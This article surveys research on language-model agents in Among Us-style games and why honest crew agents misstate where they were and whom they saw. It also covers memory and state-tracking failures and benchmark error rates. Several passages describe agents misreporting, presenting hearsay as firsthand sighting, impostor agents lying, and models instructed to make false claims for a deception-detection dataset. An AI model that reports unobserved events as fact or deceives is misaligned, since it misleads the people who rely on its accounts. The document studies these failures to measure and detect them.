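# False claims by AI agents about where they were and whom they saw: causes and detection

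## Agents that see part of a world and report on it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, acts over many steps in an environment such as a web browser, a code base, a simulated building or a game. Afterwards, people or other agents often ask it where it went, what it did and whom it met. Parts of its account can be false. Sometimes the agent has a reason to mislead, because its instructions set it against opponents. But agents also misstate their whereabouts when telling the truth would have helped them more.

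Such errors are convenient to study in hidden-role games, in which players move around a map while a secret minority works against the rest. The game engine logs every move, meeting, kill and statement, so a researcher can look up where a player really was. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 projects. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment of the same name from McGill University, the Mila institute in Quebec and several other institutions. In 270 games with three vision-language models (models that take in images as well as text), honest players were wrong in about one in seven of their checkable statements about where they were and who was with them. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, presents AmongUs-X, a benchmark of more than 8,700 games between 21 language models.

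### The loop behind a statement

A language model by itself takes a prompt and returns text once. To make it an agent, software runs it in a loop, giving it the current situation, carrying out the action it picks, and then giving it the new situation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls this software the harness. The harness usually also manages the agent's memory, so it determines how much of the past the model can read.

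The games run in discrete time steps, or ticks. The world's true state $s_t$ at tick $t$ includes which room each player is in, who is dead, and which tasks are finished. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$ that covers part of this state, a condition known as partial observability. In *AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024), an early text-only game, an agent generally learns only of events in its own room. QUACK agents get a richer view, but it still doesn't show them a player two rooms away. Each tick, they receive a map of the whole ship without the other players, a picture of the current room with the players and bodies in it, and a text summary that adds who has just entered or left.

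Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, a study of an agent that plays Pac-Man, split what happens next into perception, memory and decision. Slightly simplified, their notation is

$$z_t = V(o_t), \qquad m_t = U(m_{t-1}, z_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t).$$

Perception $V$ turns the raw observation into an interpretation $z_t$, such as "Diana is here". The update rule $U$ merges that interpretation with the old memory $m_{t-1}$ into a new memory $m_t$. The policy $\pi$ then picks an action $a_t$, which during a meeting is a sentence. A mistake in $z_t$ goes into $m_t$ and can remain there, affecting decisions long after the scene has ended.

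These functions need not be separate components. The Llama 3.2 agents in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) produce a condensed memory of recent events, a passage of reasoning and a chosen action in one structured response. A memory of this sort is text that the model wrote.

An agent's summary of its history is much shorter than the history itself, and Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe the information lost in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has observed and done so far. An ideal reasoner with the full history could hold the belief $P(s_t \mid h_t)$, a probability for each possible state $s_t$ of the world. An agent with only the summary $m_t$ must rely on $P(s_t \mid m_t)$. The summary comes from the history, so it cannot contain more information about the world than the history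 does. Each new summary starts from the previous one, so a lost detail stays lost unless the agent observes it again.

That formula concerns the present, but most questions in a meeting are about the past. Answering "Where was Diana at tick 5?" requires $P(s_5 \mid m_t)$, and an agent that estimates the present well may estimate this badly. To choose its next room, an agent needs to know where it is and which tasks remain. It needs a record of where it went at tick 3 only to answer questions about it, so it can play well up to that point without one.

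### Rooms, kills and meetings

This family of games goes back to Mafia, a party game that Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 as a psychology student in Moscow. A few players secretly belong to the mafia, the others do not know who they are, and play alternates between secret killings and open debate about whom to throw out. Among Us, which the studio Innersloth released in 2018, sets the same conflict on a map. Most players are crew members, who must finish tasks in particular rooms. One or more are impostors, who have no real tasks, look like everyone else and can kill a crew member nearby. When somebody reports a body or presses an emergency button, movement stops for a meeting, where the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whether to eject someone. The crew wins by finishing all its tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win once they match the remaining crew in number.

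Versions for language models keep this basic structure but differ in the details. In QUACK, six players, one of them an impostor, move among ten rooms, and the corridors between rooms take one to three ticks to walk. (Its crew members are called "Geese" and its impostors "Ducks", after the game Goose Goose Duck.) AmongUs-X has 14 rooms, five to seven players and one or two impostors, who can also travel through vents that the crew can't use. If time runs out, the crew wins in QUACK and the impostors win in AmongUs-X, so an impostor that only hides until then loses in QUACK but wins in AmongUs-X. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes a version with eight players, two of them impostors, in which each agent sees through a first-person camera.

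In all these games, players make many checkable statements during meetings. A body lay in one room, so the survivors want to know who was near it, and the obvious defence is an alibi. Mirakhor contrasts this with Mafia, Avalon and other purely conversational games, which have no map for players' statements to refer to. In Among Us, Mirakhor writes, every alibi is a claim about the simulator's record of who went where. The prompts also encourage such statements. QUACK's instructions tell crew members who speak early to state their route, whom they encountered and where, what those players were doing, and whether and when they saw the victim.

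In 30 games with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in every seat, an average game lasted only 18 ticks and had 1.1 meetings, but Yuan and colleagues extracted about 60 separate claims per game from the talk, including accusations.

### Location claims and sighting claims

A location claim states that a player was in a given place or took a given route at some time, such as "Diana was in Weapons" or "I went from Cafeteria to Medbay". A sighting claim states that the speaker saw another player in a given place at some time, such as "I saw Diana in Weapons".

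"Diana was in Weapons" is true if Diana was there, but "I saw Diana in Weapons" also requires that the speaker was in a position to see her. An agent that never entered Weapons can be right about where Diana was and still make a false sighting claim. The truth of both claims also depends on the time they refer to. If Diana crossed Weapons at tick 2 and died in Storage at tick 6, a claim to have seen her in Weapons "early on" may be true, but a claim to have seen her there "just before the meeting" is false. Speakers are often vague about which time they mean.

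A crew member's claim about where it was or whom it saw counts as a spatial hallucination when the event log contradicts it. The definition covers only the contradiction and the speaker's role. It doesn't include a cause, although the word "hallucination" suggests a particular kind of fault inside the model.

### Five ways to be wrong about Diana

If an agent says at a meeting, "I saw Diana in Weapons", but the log records no such encounter, the false claim could have several different causes.

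The agent may have misread the scene. In that case, it was in Weapons with Eve at tick 5, $V$ returned the wrong name, and every later step worked correctly. Alternatively, the agent may have read the scene correctly when it met Diana in Security, but a later rewrite of its memory summary moved the encounter to Weapons.

The agent may also be repeating hearsay. Alice may have said earlier that Diana was in Weapons, and the agent, having taken this in alongside its own observations, later reported it as something it had seen. Mirakhor saw agents do this in the older simulator that AmongUs-X was developed from. The thesis gives the example of an agent that claims to have seen Player 3 use a vent when it had only heard someone allege it. In such a case, Diana may well have been in Weapons, even though the agent did not see her there.

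A guess rests on even less evidence. The agent's memory has nothing for tick 5, but Diana seemed to be heading toward Weapons a little earlier. The agent's instructions are to give names and places, so the model supplies them. A guess can still be true. If the two players did meet in Weapons and the memory has lost it, the sentence will match the log, even though the agent had no grounds for it.

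An agent can also lie, meaning that it has the correct record but states something else in order to mislead. In the game Among Us, impostors have strong reasons to lie, while crew members seldom have any. The dataset in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to detect sabotage and deception, needed false statements from crew members. All 1,616 of its examples came from models that replayed a situation with an added instruction to make a specific false claim.

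Yuan and colleagues write that agents "misremember or misreport where they were and whom they saw". An agent misremembers when its record of what happened is false, and misreports when its record is correct but it states something else. Misread scenes and false memories both leave a false record. Lies are misreports, and so are innocent slips, where the memory text contains "Security" but the agent writes "Weapons". Hearsay can lead to either, depending on whether the agent stored "Alice says Diana was in Weapons" or just "Diana in Weapons". A pure guess doesn't fit either definition well, because the agent has no record.

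The distinction matters in practice because a better memory will not help an agent that has the correct entry in its prompt but states something else. In QUACK, an agent's running memory contains the rooms it has occupied, the movements it has witnessed, the players it has met and the transcripts of earlier meetings. Yuan and colleagues do not say whether the model or the harness writes these entries, so it is hard to tell which fault is more common. If the harness compiles them directly from the engine, they are presumably correct, and many of the false claims would be misreports.

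The wording of a claim reveals little about whether it is true or why the agent made it. In one game, a GPT-5.5 crew member said, "I saw Diana alive in Security at ticks 2–3", and added that Diana then left toward Weapons, which matched Alice's account of seeing her there around tick 5. According to the game log, Diana was already dead. The crew member's statement could be a false memory, a guess, or a story that the model fitted to Alice's testimony.

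### How far back the agent has to reach

Researchers often describe the difficulty in these games as "long-horizon". Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. They distinguish this from long context (how much text a model can attend to at once) and long-term memory (whether information survives to a later step or session). The relevant difficulty for a claim about place is narrower, namely that the answer depends on events many steps back. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) calls the gap between an event and the decision that depends on it the correlation horizon. If an agent sees something at tick 5 and needs that information at a meeting at tick 18, the correlation horizon is 18 − 5 + 1 = 14 steps.

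*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) defines a related quantity, a policy's memory length, as the smallest number of recent steps that determines how the agent behaves. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), a paper on robot control, applies the idea to tasks and treats memory as a problem exactly when the task depends on events older than the history in the policy's input.

By that test, QUACK's memory problem comes almost entirely from how its harness works rather than from the length of its games. A game uses about 297,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which models read) over 107.5 model calls, or about 2,800 tokens per call. One player's share of the whole game is around 50,000 tokens, which current models can read at once. But each call supplies only the current observation, the running memory and, during a meeting, the discussion so far. The speaker can learn about anything before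 the current tick only from that memory or from what other players say.

The distances are also fairly short. Mean game length in QUACK ranged from 13.7 to 25.5 ticks, depending on which models played, and survivors restart in random rooms after each meeting, so no route continues past a meeting. AmongUs-X limits games to 20, 30 or 40 timesteps, depending on the configuration, and the clock in a sample game in *Telling FIBS* runs to 50. These are maximums, while QUACK's figures are averages of games that mostly ended early. Moving to the next room takes one timestep in AmongUs-X and up to three ticks in QUACK, so twenty timesteps in AmongUs-X may include far more rooms and encounters than twenty ticks in QUACK.

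## How often crew members misstate where they were and whom they saw

The QUACK experiment, which Yuan and colleagues released in May 2026, is the most direct measurement so far of how often agents with no reason to lie misstate where they were and whom they saw. A later revision added confidence intervals to the results.

### What a crew member has to remember

Fourteen corridors connect the ship's ten rooms. Each of the five crew members has five tasks in particular rooms and must stay there for several ticks to finish each one. The one impostor gets fake tasks that look the same, and it must wait five ticks between kills.

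Crew members entered an average of only 3.4 to 4.6 different rooms per game, depending on which models played. A complete and honest account of a game would therefore list only about four rooms and the other players who were there.

Every prompt also includes the agent's running memory of rooms, encounters and movements, which helps it keep track of where it was and whom it saw. The text summary repeats what the picture of the room shows, so an agent that misreads the picture can still read the names in the text. The summary also gives which direction a departing player went.

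Two features of the engine make it harder for agents to give an accurate account. First, within each tick, the engine queries the living agents one at a time in random order and carries out each agent's action before querying the next, so two agents in the same room at the same tick can see different people there. Second, the player who calls a meeting speaks first, and the others follow in random order, each reading everything said so far before giving their own account.

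### One claim in seven

Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, all with the same prompts. They ran 30 games for each of the nine pairings of a crew model with an impostor model, so each model supplied the crew in 90 games. In three of the pairings, one model filled all six seats. Every crew was a single model, so the results describe how each model reports when its crewmates are copies of itself. Every pairing used the same 30 random seeds, which are numbers that fix how a game is set up.

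For each game, they computed the rate

$$H = \frac{F + W}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of location and sighting claims by crew members that the log can settle. $F$ is the number of those claims that are plainly false, and $W$ is the number that put something in the wrong room. Claims that the log can't settle do not count at all. A claim that was true only briefly, such as "I was there the whole time" from a player who passed through, counts in $N$ but not as an error.

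Averaged over all 270 games, 15.1% of crew members' checkable claims about where they were and whom they saw were wrong, or about one in seven. If errors were independent, a speaker who made five such claims would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one wrong. They probably aren't independent, because an agent that has misplaced one part of its route is likely to be wrong about the people it met there too, so the errors may cluster in fewer speeches.

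Claude's crews had the lowest rate, 11.5% (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 14.1). The rate was 16.4% (13.6 to 19.2) for GPT-5.5's crews and 17.3% (14.6 to 20.1) for Gemini's. Yuan and colleagues calculated these intervals by drawing 30 seeds at random, with repeats, 20,000 times, keeping games that shared a seed together.

The data do not show a clear difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Claude's lead looks more reliable. Its interval overlaps slightly with GPT-5.5's, but the 4.9-point gap is roughly two and a half times its standard error if we treat the two sets of games as independent. Part of the gap may come from how the rates were averaged over games.

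### The crew member who saw Diana

The GPT-5.5 crew member who reported seeing Diana after her death said Diana was in Security at ticks 2 and 3. It also said it "specifically saw her leave Security toward Weapons at tick 4", which is consistent with Alice's sighting around tick 5.

The speech consists of two sighting claims and an inference. Both sightings include a name, a room, a time and, for the departure, a direction, as a real entry in the agent's memory would. The inference ties them to another player's testimony. If the corridor takes one tick, somebody who leaves Security at tick 4 reaches Weapons at tick 5, when Alice says she saw her. This agreement is weak evidence that either of them is right, because the speaker had Alice's account before giving its own, but a listener would find it persuasive.

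If the crew believed the story, they would think that Diana died at tick 5 or later and that a second witness had confirmed Alice's account. Any player with an alibi from tick 5 onward would then look innocent, even one who had killed Diana earlier.

Yuan and colleagues do not give the tick at which Diana died, so it is unclear how much of the speech is false. For both sightings to be entirely false, she must have been dead by tick 2. That is possible only if the impostor can kill from the start, without first waiting out the five-tick cooldown, and the description of the rules doesn't specify whether it can. If she died just before tick 4, the sighting in Security was true and only the departure was invented. In either case, Alice's sighting, as the speaker relays it, was also false. Either Alice was a crew member who made the same error as the speaker, or she was the impostor and the speaker,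 an honest player, had vouched for her lie.

### Which agent is the strongest

Yuan and colleagues write in their abstract that "even the strongest agent" hallucinates 15.1% of its verifiable spatial claims. That is the average over all three models, none of which had that rate as a crew. The figure should be 11.5%, 16.4% or 17.3%, depending on which model one considers strongest.

The paper also says that the error rate "tracks model strength", because Claude's crews made the fewest errors. But it calls GPT-5.5 the strongest crew in the study, because it won the most games, and GPT-5.5's error rate was close to the highest. Claude might be the strongest on some other measure, but the paper doesn't name one. Three models, two of them nearly tied, are also too few to show much of a trend. The paper's wording suggests that these errors will fade as models improve, but the experiment gives no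 basis for predicting that.

### Whether longer games cause the errors

Yuan and colleagues call the hallucination rate the clearest evidence that the difficulty is "genuinely long-horizon and partially observed". If distance in time were the cause, agents should misstate older events more often. QUACK did not test this by varying the length of the games. Length differed only because some games ended sooner than others, so the averages for the nine pairings are a poor substitute for a controlled experiment, but they are still worth comparing from the shortest games to the longest.

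| Crew | Impostor | Mean length in ticks | False location and sighting claims (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7 | 19.1% (14.8 to 23.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 17.3 | 12.6% (9.8 to 15.7) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 18.2 | 12.4% (9.0 to 15.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 15.5% (11.7 to 19.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 10.3% (6.9 to 13.6) |
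| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.7 | 11.7% (6.9 to 17.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8 | 15.5% (10.6 to 20.8) |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9 | 17.6% (13.5 to 21.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.5 | 20.8% (17.7 to 24.0) |

The longest games had the highest error rate, but the shortest games had the second highest. Over all nine pairings, the correlation between length and error rate is about 0.2. Without the first row it rises to about 0.76, so whether longer games appear to have more errors depends almost entirely on whether one treats that pairing as an outlier. Separating the crews by model doesn't settle the question either, because Gemini's crews made the most errors in their longest games, while GPT-5.5's and Claude's made the most in their shortest.

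Long horizons don't easily explain the error rate in the first row. Each of those 30 games had one meeting, so crew members were describing a single unbroken stretch of play. That stretch averaged no more than about 14 ticks, and a typical crew member had been in three or four rooms during it. They still got 19.1% of their checkable claims wrong. Longer games may well raise the error rate, but agents evidently make these mistakes in short games too.

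The table also suggests that the impostor affects the crew's error rate, even though the rate excludes the impostor's own claims. GPT-5.5's crews were wrong 12.4% of the time against an impostor running the same model and 19.1% of the time against Claude, with the same prompts and seeds. Averaged over the three models, the rate was 12.7% when the impostor ran the same model as the crew and 16.2% when it ran a different one. With 30 games per pairing, some of this difference is surely noise. If the effect is real, the impostor must be changing what crew members experience or hear. For example, it might change who meets whom, or tell stories at the meeting that crew members then repeat as their own.

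The length of a game is in any case a crude stand-in for how far back a speaker has to reach, since an agent at a meeting at tick 20 may be talking about tick 19. A better test would take each claim separately and compute the lag

$$k = t_{\text{meeting}} - t_{\text{event}},$$

then check whether the error rate rises with $k$. Yuan and colleagues' software already assigns each claim to a window of ticks, and they have released their logs, so this would not require any new games. It would require some care. If speakers are vaguer about older events, their claims will cover wider windows and be easier to satisfy, which would hide part of any decline.

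QUACK also has no comparison for partial observability, because no crew played with the whole ship in view. The only test that changed what agents perceive removed the images and kept the text, and the error rate rose. QUACK shows that these errors occur in short, partially observed games, even when the agent's prompt includes a record of its own movements, but not that the game's length or the restricted view causes them.

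### Other games and newer models

A second measurement from a similar game would show how much the 15.1% depends on QUACK's design. Yuan and colleagues expect the absolute numbers to change with larger maps, more players or more impostors.

In *SocialGrid*, Shindo, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight models in a grid-world game modelled on Among Us. They left discussion out of the meetings to test whether agents can identify impostors from behaviour alone, so there are no location or sighting claims to check.

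They did, however, vary the size of the world, which QUACK did not. As the number of rooms went from 4 to 16, the agents had more trouble moving around and finishing their work, and their task performance fell from 0.46 to 0.30. The accuracy of their votes stayed close to the 33% that random voting would achieve. Because the game has no speech, it can't measure whether a larger map would also make the agents worse at recounting where they had been.

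Shindo and colleagues also classified the reasons that crew members gave for 64,184 votes. In some, the voter claimed to have seen something, such as a player moving "erratically". Researchers could in principle check these claims against a log, but Shindo and colleagues scored whether each vote was for an impostor, not whether the reason was true.

The Minecraft game in *Lies We Can See*, called MineAmongUs, does have spoken meetings. A language model labels the deceptive acts in each game, including invented alibis and fake eyewitness testimony, but only for impostors, so a crew member who names the wrong room isn't counted. A rate for crew members would also be hard to compare with QUACK's, because the harness gives both roles a full map with the last known positions of other players. The experimenters added this map because impostors with only a first-person view made no kills in ten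 games. The study covers 12 models, but none of QUACK's three.

Two studies of text-based Among Us games do not measure how often crew members make false claims. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* sorts utterances by type of speech and type of deception, which does not yield an error rate against the log. *Telling FIBS* remarks that crew members "rarely lie", which seems to conflict with QUACK. For its dataset, a judge model compared each meeting statement with what the player knew, and the researchers kept only the statements on which two passes of the judge agreed. If one claim in seven were false in those games, crew members should have made plenty of false statements, and the researchers would have had little need to obtain them by instruction.

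The models were different, and the prompt contained a summary of the game written by the harness, so the agents may have been more accurate. The judge may also have let innocent slips pass, or the word "lie" may refer only to deliberate falsehoods. Choosing between these explanations would require a count of crew members' errors before the filtering.

Mirakhor's AmongUs-X is the project most similar to QUACK, but its map and rules differ enough that an error rate from one game wouldn't apply directly to the other. No other project appears to have published how often crew members' statements about where they were and whom they saw conflict with the game's log.

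OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released successors to the three models in QUACK, but nobody appears to have published the same audit for any of them. Cost doesn't explain this, since the engine and the checking software are public, and thirty games with a new model in every seat would use about nine million tokens at GPT-5.5's average.

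## Losing track of position and time

QUACK's audit counts false claims but does not trace them to a step in the agent's loop. An agent that forgets nothing can still make a false claim because it misread a scene. It can also read every scene correctly and still be wrong about where the other players are, because they move while out of its sight. This second fault is a failure of state tracking, which means keeping track of where things are as events change their positions.

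### One missed departure

Imagine a round in which a player who changes rooms spends one tick in the corridor and enters the next room on the tick after. Bob, a crew member, reads each observation correctly. When he has no news of Diana, he assumes that she is still where he last saw her. His estimate $\hat{\ell}_t$ of her location at tick $t$ is therefore

$$\hat{\ell}_t = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } o_t \text{ shows Diana in room } r, \\ \hat{\ell}_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

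| Tick | What Bob observes | Where Diana is | Where Bob places her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Diana, in Security with him | Security | Security |
| 4 | The corridor to Electrical | Security | Security |
| 5 | Eve, in Electrical with him | Corridor to Weapons | Security |
| 6 | Eve leaving toward Security | Weapons, where the impostor kills her | Security |
| 7 | An empty room | Dead in Weapons | Security, with Eve |

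Bob missed one event, Diana's departure at tick 5. He now believes that she was in Security at tick 6 and that Eve joined her there at tick 7. When somebody finds the body in Weapons at tick 10, he also concludes that Diana can't have reached Weapons before tick 9. If a witness saw the impostor in Cafeteria at tick 9, Bob will then vouch for the killer.

If Bob states these beliefs at the meeting, they will conflict with the event log, even though he did see Diana in Security and Eve heading there. He mistakenly treated the lack of news about Diana as evidence that she had stayed in Security. A note reading "Security, last seen at tick 3" would have helped, because she could have reached another room by tick 6.

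QUACK's agents are often in Bob's position, because they miss every departure from rooms other than their own.

### Reading, remembering and predicting

A test needs separate questions about each of these skills to show which one fails. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests them separately in small tile worlds containing balls, keys, doors, rivers, fires and floods. The 33 hand-made levels have 839 questions in total. For each level, the experimenters control which part of the world the model sees and how the software describes it in text. The simulator holds the complete state of the world, so a program can work out the right answer to every question without a human or a second model as judge, and any wrong answer counts as a hallucination.

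Some questions are only about what is in view, such as how many blue balls there are. For memory questions, the model must combine several earlier observations, and for causal questions it must predict a consequence, such as which tiles a flood will have covered a few steps later. The model should decline to answer a fourth kind because it lacks the evidence, and a fifth kind consists of compound questions about tours of several rooms. The overall rates below include these last two kinds.

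| Model | Errors on what is in view | Errors on memory | Errors on consequences | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 17.2% | 29.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.9% | 39.0% | 30.9% | 28.1% |

GPT-5.5 misread the scene only 0.4% of the time, but it got about one memory question in 17 and one prediction in four wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, however, did about equally well on reading and memory. The older and newer models differ most in reading. GPT-4o-mini misread the scene about a third of the time, while its predictions were only slightly worse than GPT-5.5's. All of these scenes were text, so the 0.4% doesn't measure how well GPT-5.5 reads pictures.

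The memory level most like Diana's case has a river that carries objects east at a fixed speed. The model has to work out where they are from where they started and how many steps have passed. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 10.0% of these questions after six steps and 22.9% after nine. The increase may not be due to elapsed time alone, because eight of the 15 model configurations did better at nine steps than at six. One object has also dried out by the ninth step, so the two versions differ in more than the number of steps.

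The length of a walk seems to matter more when the agent goes through many rooms. In a second experiment, Liu, Gangal and colleagues asked models questions during a walk and divided each route into fifths. On the multi-room levels, the error rate rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points from one fifth to the next. The rise was 4.1 points in a level with three zones and 8.2 in one with seven. On the other kinds of level, the rate stayed almost flat or fell slightly.

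These slopes show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. GPT-5.5 got 40.7% of the questions wrong in this experiment even when it only watched the walk, against 5.0% in the main test, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. QUACK's crew members visit about four rooms per game, near the easy end of this range.

### How the observation is written down

HalluWorld describes its worlds in three formats. GPT-5.5's error rate was 1.1% with the "symbolic" format, a list of objects; 3.1% with the "grid" format, a map drawn in text characters; and 21.3% with the "memory" format, which combines both and adds earlier observations. This might suggest that showing a model its own history increases its error rate.

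The three figures come from different levels, though. Liu, Gangal and colleagues used the memory format on 13 levels (all nine causal levels and four of the memory levels) and used no other format on those. Most of the questions behind the 21.3% were therefore causal questions, which GPT-5.5 gets wrong a quarter of the time in any case.

The walking experiment offers a fairer comparison because it ran the same worlds in both formats. The memory format produced fewer errors than the grid in five of eight causal worlds. The grid did better by 5.5 to 19.0 points in four of the five worlds that test whether a model can identify what it can't determine. The memory format's high error rate in the main test is therefore mostly due to harder levels, and whether the format itself helps depends on the question.

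Lists outperform drawn maps more consistently. In the same-world comparison, the symbolic format beat the grid in five of six perception worlds and six of seven multi-room worlds, by about 1 to 39 points. QUACK's text summary is closer to a list, so it should be one of the easier formats for its agents to read.

### Taking the pictures away

QUACK's agents get two images along with a text summary. To test whether misread images were causing false sightings, Yuan and colleagues ran 30 games with GPT-5.5 in every seat, using the same seeds as before but removing both images. The crew's spatial hallucination rate rose from 12.4% to 17.4%.

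If misread pictures caused most of the false claims, removing the pictures should have sharply lowered the rate. It did not, so most of the errors must come from elsewhere, such as how agents keep track of events or how they turn their records into speech. The pictures may still cause some errors, as long as they prevent at least as many.

Losing the map may explain the rise in the error rate. Only the picture of the whole ship shows an agent how all ten rooms connect, because the text lists just the neighbouring ones. Without the picture, crew members spent less of their time on tasks (74.8% of their ticks, down from 78.6%), and the average game grew from 18.2 to 20.6 ticks. They had longer and more roundabout routes to describe, which could have raised the error rate even if the pictures did not directly affect what they said at meetings.

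It is also uncertain whether the rise is real. The 95% interval for the games with pictures runs from 9.0% to 15.9%, and Yuan and colleagues give none for the text-only games. If those were about as noisy, the standard error of the difference would be roughly

$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.5 \text{ points},$$

and the interval for the 5-point rise would run from about 0 to 10. Matching the seeds might narrow it, but two games with the same start diverge as soon as one agent acts differently. GPT-5.5's crews also had rates of 17.6% and 19.1% with the pictures in place, when another model played the impostor.

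From thirty games, we therefore can't distinguish no effect from a near doubling of the error rate. Nor can we tell which of the two images matters, or whether Claude and Gemini would respond the same way. The results do make a large fall in the error rate unlikely, though we would expect one if vision were the main problem.

### A wall that became floor

In a November 2026 Pac-Man study by Wang and colleagues, a misreading persisted in an agent's memory. The agent, based on the small vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B, kept a map of the maze that it had read from screenshots. The model once reported five ghosts in a game that has four. The harness rejected that reading and fell back on a second one, which placed Pac-Man one cell too far to the right, inside a wall.

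The update rule treated any cell Pac-Man occupied as floor, so it replaced the wall with floor in the stored map. The next reading located Pac-Man correctly ($z_t$), but the wall was still missing from the map ($m_t$). This is a single case, in a scene where a ghost also overlapped a wall for unexplained reasons, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

An agent can lose track of its position even when it reads the screen very accurately. In one test on 72 transcriptions of whole screens, the model got 37,797 of 37,800 cells right, but three of the 72 maps contained an error. If the agent trusts every reading when it updates its position, a single misread cell can make that position wrong.

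Wang and colleagues fixed the harness by storing the walls, the pellets and the moving characters separately, so that a misplaced character could no longer alter a wall. They also tested new rules for the pellets on three recorded stretches of play, 405 actions in all. The old pellet memory was wrong after 239 of those actions, and the new one after none. The new version also received more detailed feedback from the game, so the improvement was not due to the rules alone.

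Even a correct record of positions can leave out the directions of travel that an agent needs. In 292 of 431 game states, the agent's safety check rejected every move it tested. Supplying the ghosts' true directions reduced that number to 92, while more precise positions made no difference. The model was poor at judging direction from screenshots. Shown two successive screenshots, it gave a direction for 21 ghosts that the researchers could identify, but it answered "up" every time and was right twice. Subtracting the old positions from the new ones gave 23 correct directions out of 27. QUACK avoids this problem by giving its agents text that states which way a departing player went.

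### Why long chains of updates fail

The way language models work partly explains their difficulty with tracking. Nearly all are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers, each handling all positions in the text at once. A person following a story can update a mental picture after every sentence, but a transformer has only as many successive steps as it has layers, unless it writes intermediate results down and reads them back.

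*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how three older open models keep track of objects. The models read short texts in which objects were put into, removed from or moved between seven boxes, and were then asked what one box contained. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers used to read a fact from a model's internal activity. In CodeLlama-13B, just before the answer, the probes identified whether a mentioned object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, but they identified each object's box less than 30% of the time. The model evidently gathered the relevant mentions once the question named a box, rather than keeping a running inventory of all the boxes.

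A weakness of this method is that the models marked a removed object as gone from every box, not just one. When a text said to remove a hat from Box 0, although the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama wrongly left it out of Box 3 in 84% of cases. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When a text removed an object and later put it back, CodeLlama still left it out 62% of the time, but Llama only 1%. A player who leaves Security and later returns poses a similar problem. Llama's result suggests that larger models can overcome it, and nobody has shown that QUACK's models use the same shortcut.

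Newer models have trouble with a different kind of update, one that depends on the old value. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) distinguishes these updates from ones that state a new value. "Diana is in Weapons" states a new value, $x_t = c$. "Diana moved two rooms clockwise" depends on the old one, $x_t = x_{t-1} + 2$, so it gives her location only if you know where she was before. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on updates that state a new value, but fell to chance on updates that depend on the old one once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

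A simple calculation shows why the second kind is harder. Suppose a model mishandles each update with probability $p$, independently of the others. If every update states the new value, only the last one matters and the final answer is wrong with probability $p$. If every update builds on the one before, a single mistake usually spoils everything after it, and the probability of at least one mistake in $n$ updates is

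$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 20$, that is about 18%.

Missing information makes the task harder still. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) studied programs whose printed output occasionally reveals a variable's value. They argue that tracking values in code is difficult in general because some of the actions that change them can't be fully observed. Bob has the same difficulty with Diana. Seeing her again would correct his estimate, but until then he is relying on one that may be out of date.

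Writing out the intermediate steps can help a great deal. HalluWorld includes a chess task in which the model reads 25 to 88 moves without seeing a board and counts one side's losses. GPT-5.5 made no errors when it could reason at length first, but was wrong 85.4% of the time when it couldn't. In the tile worlds, however, GPT-5.5's overall error rate was 4.8% both with no reasoning and with a high reasoning budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate in predicting consequences rose from 19.7% without extended reasoning to 27.1% with the maximum. Extra reasoning seems to help when there are many explicit updates to work through.

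These limits probably explain little of QUACK's error rate. An average QUACK call contains about 2,800 tokens, well below the lengths at which the newer models failed. The agent is also told directly most of what it needs for an honest account, such as which room it was in and which players were there. Long chains matter more for an agent that has to infer where somebody went from a series of moves, or one that works for hours before anyone questions it.

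### Facing west

An agent can also be given the right information and act as if it didn't have it. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (August 2026), Mao and Perrault put the small model Qwen3-4B in a game where agents clean up dirt with a beam that fires in the direction they face. In one example, the prompt told the agent that it was facing west and gave coordinates that put the nearest dirt to its north. The agent fired without turning and hit sand. Qwen3-4B never chose to turn in 5,250 calls.

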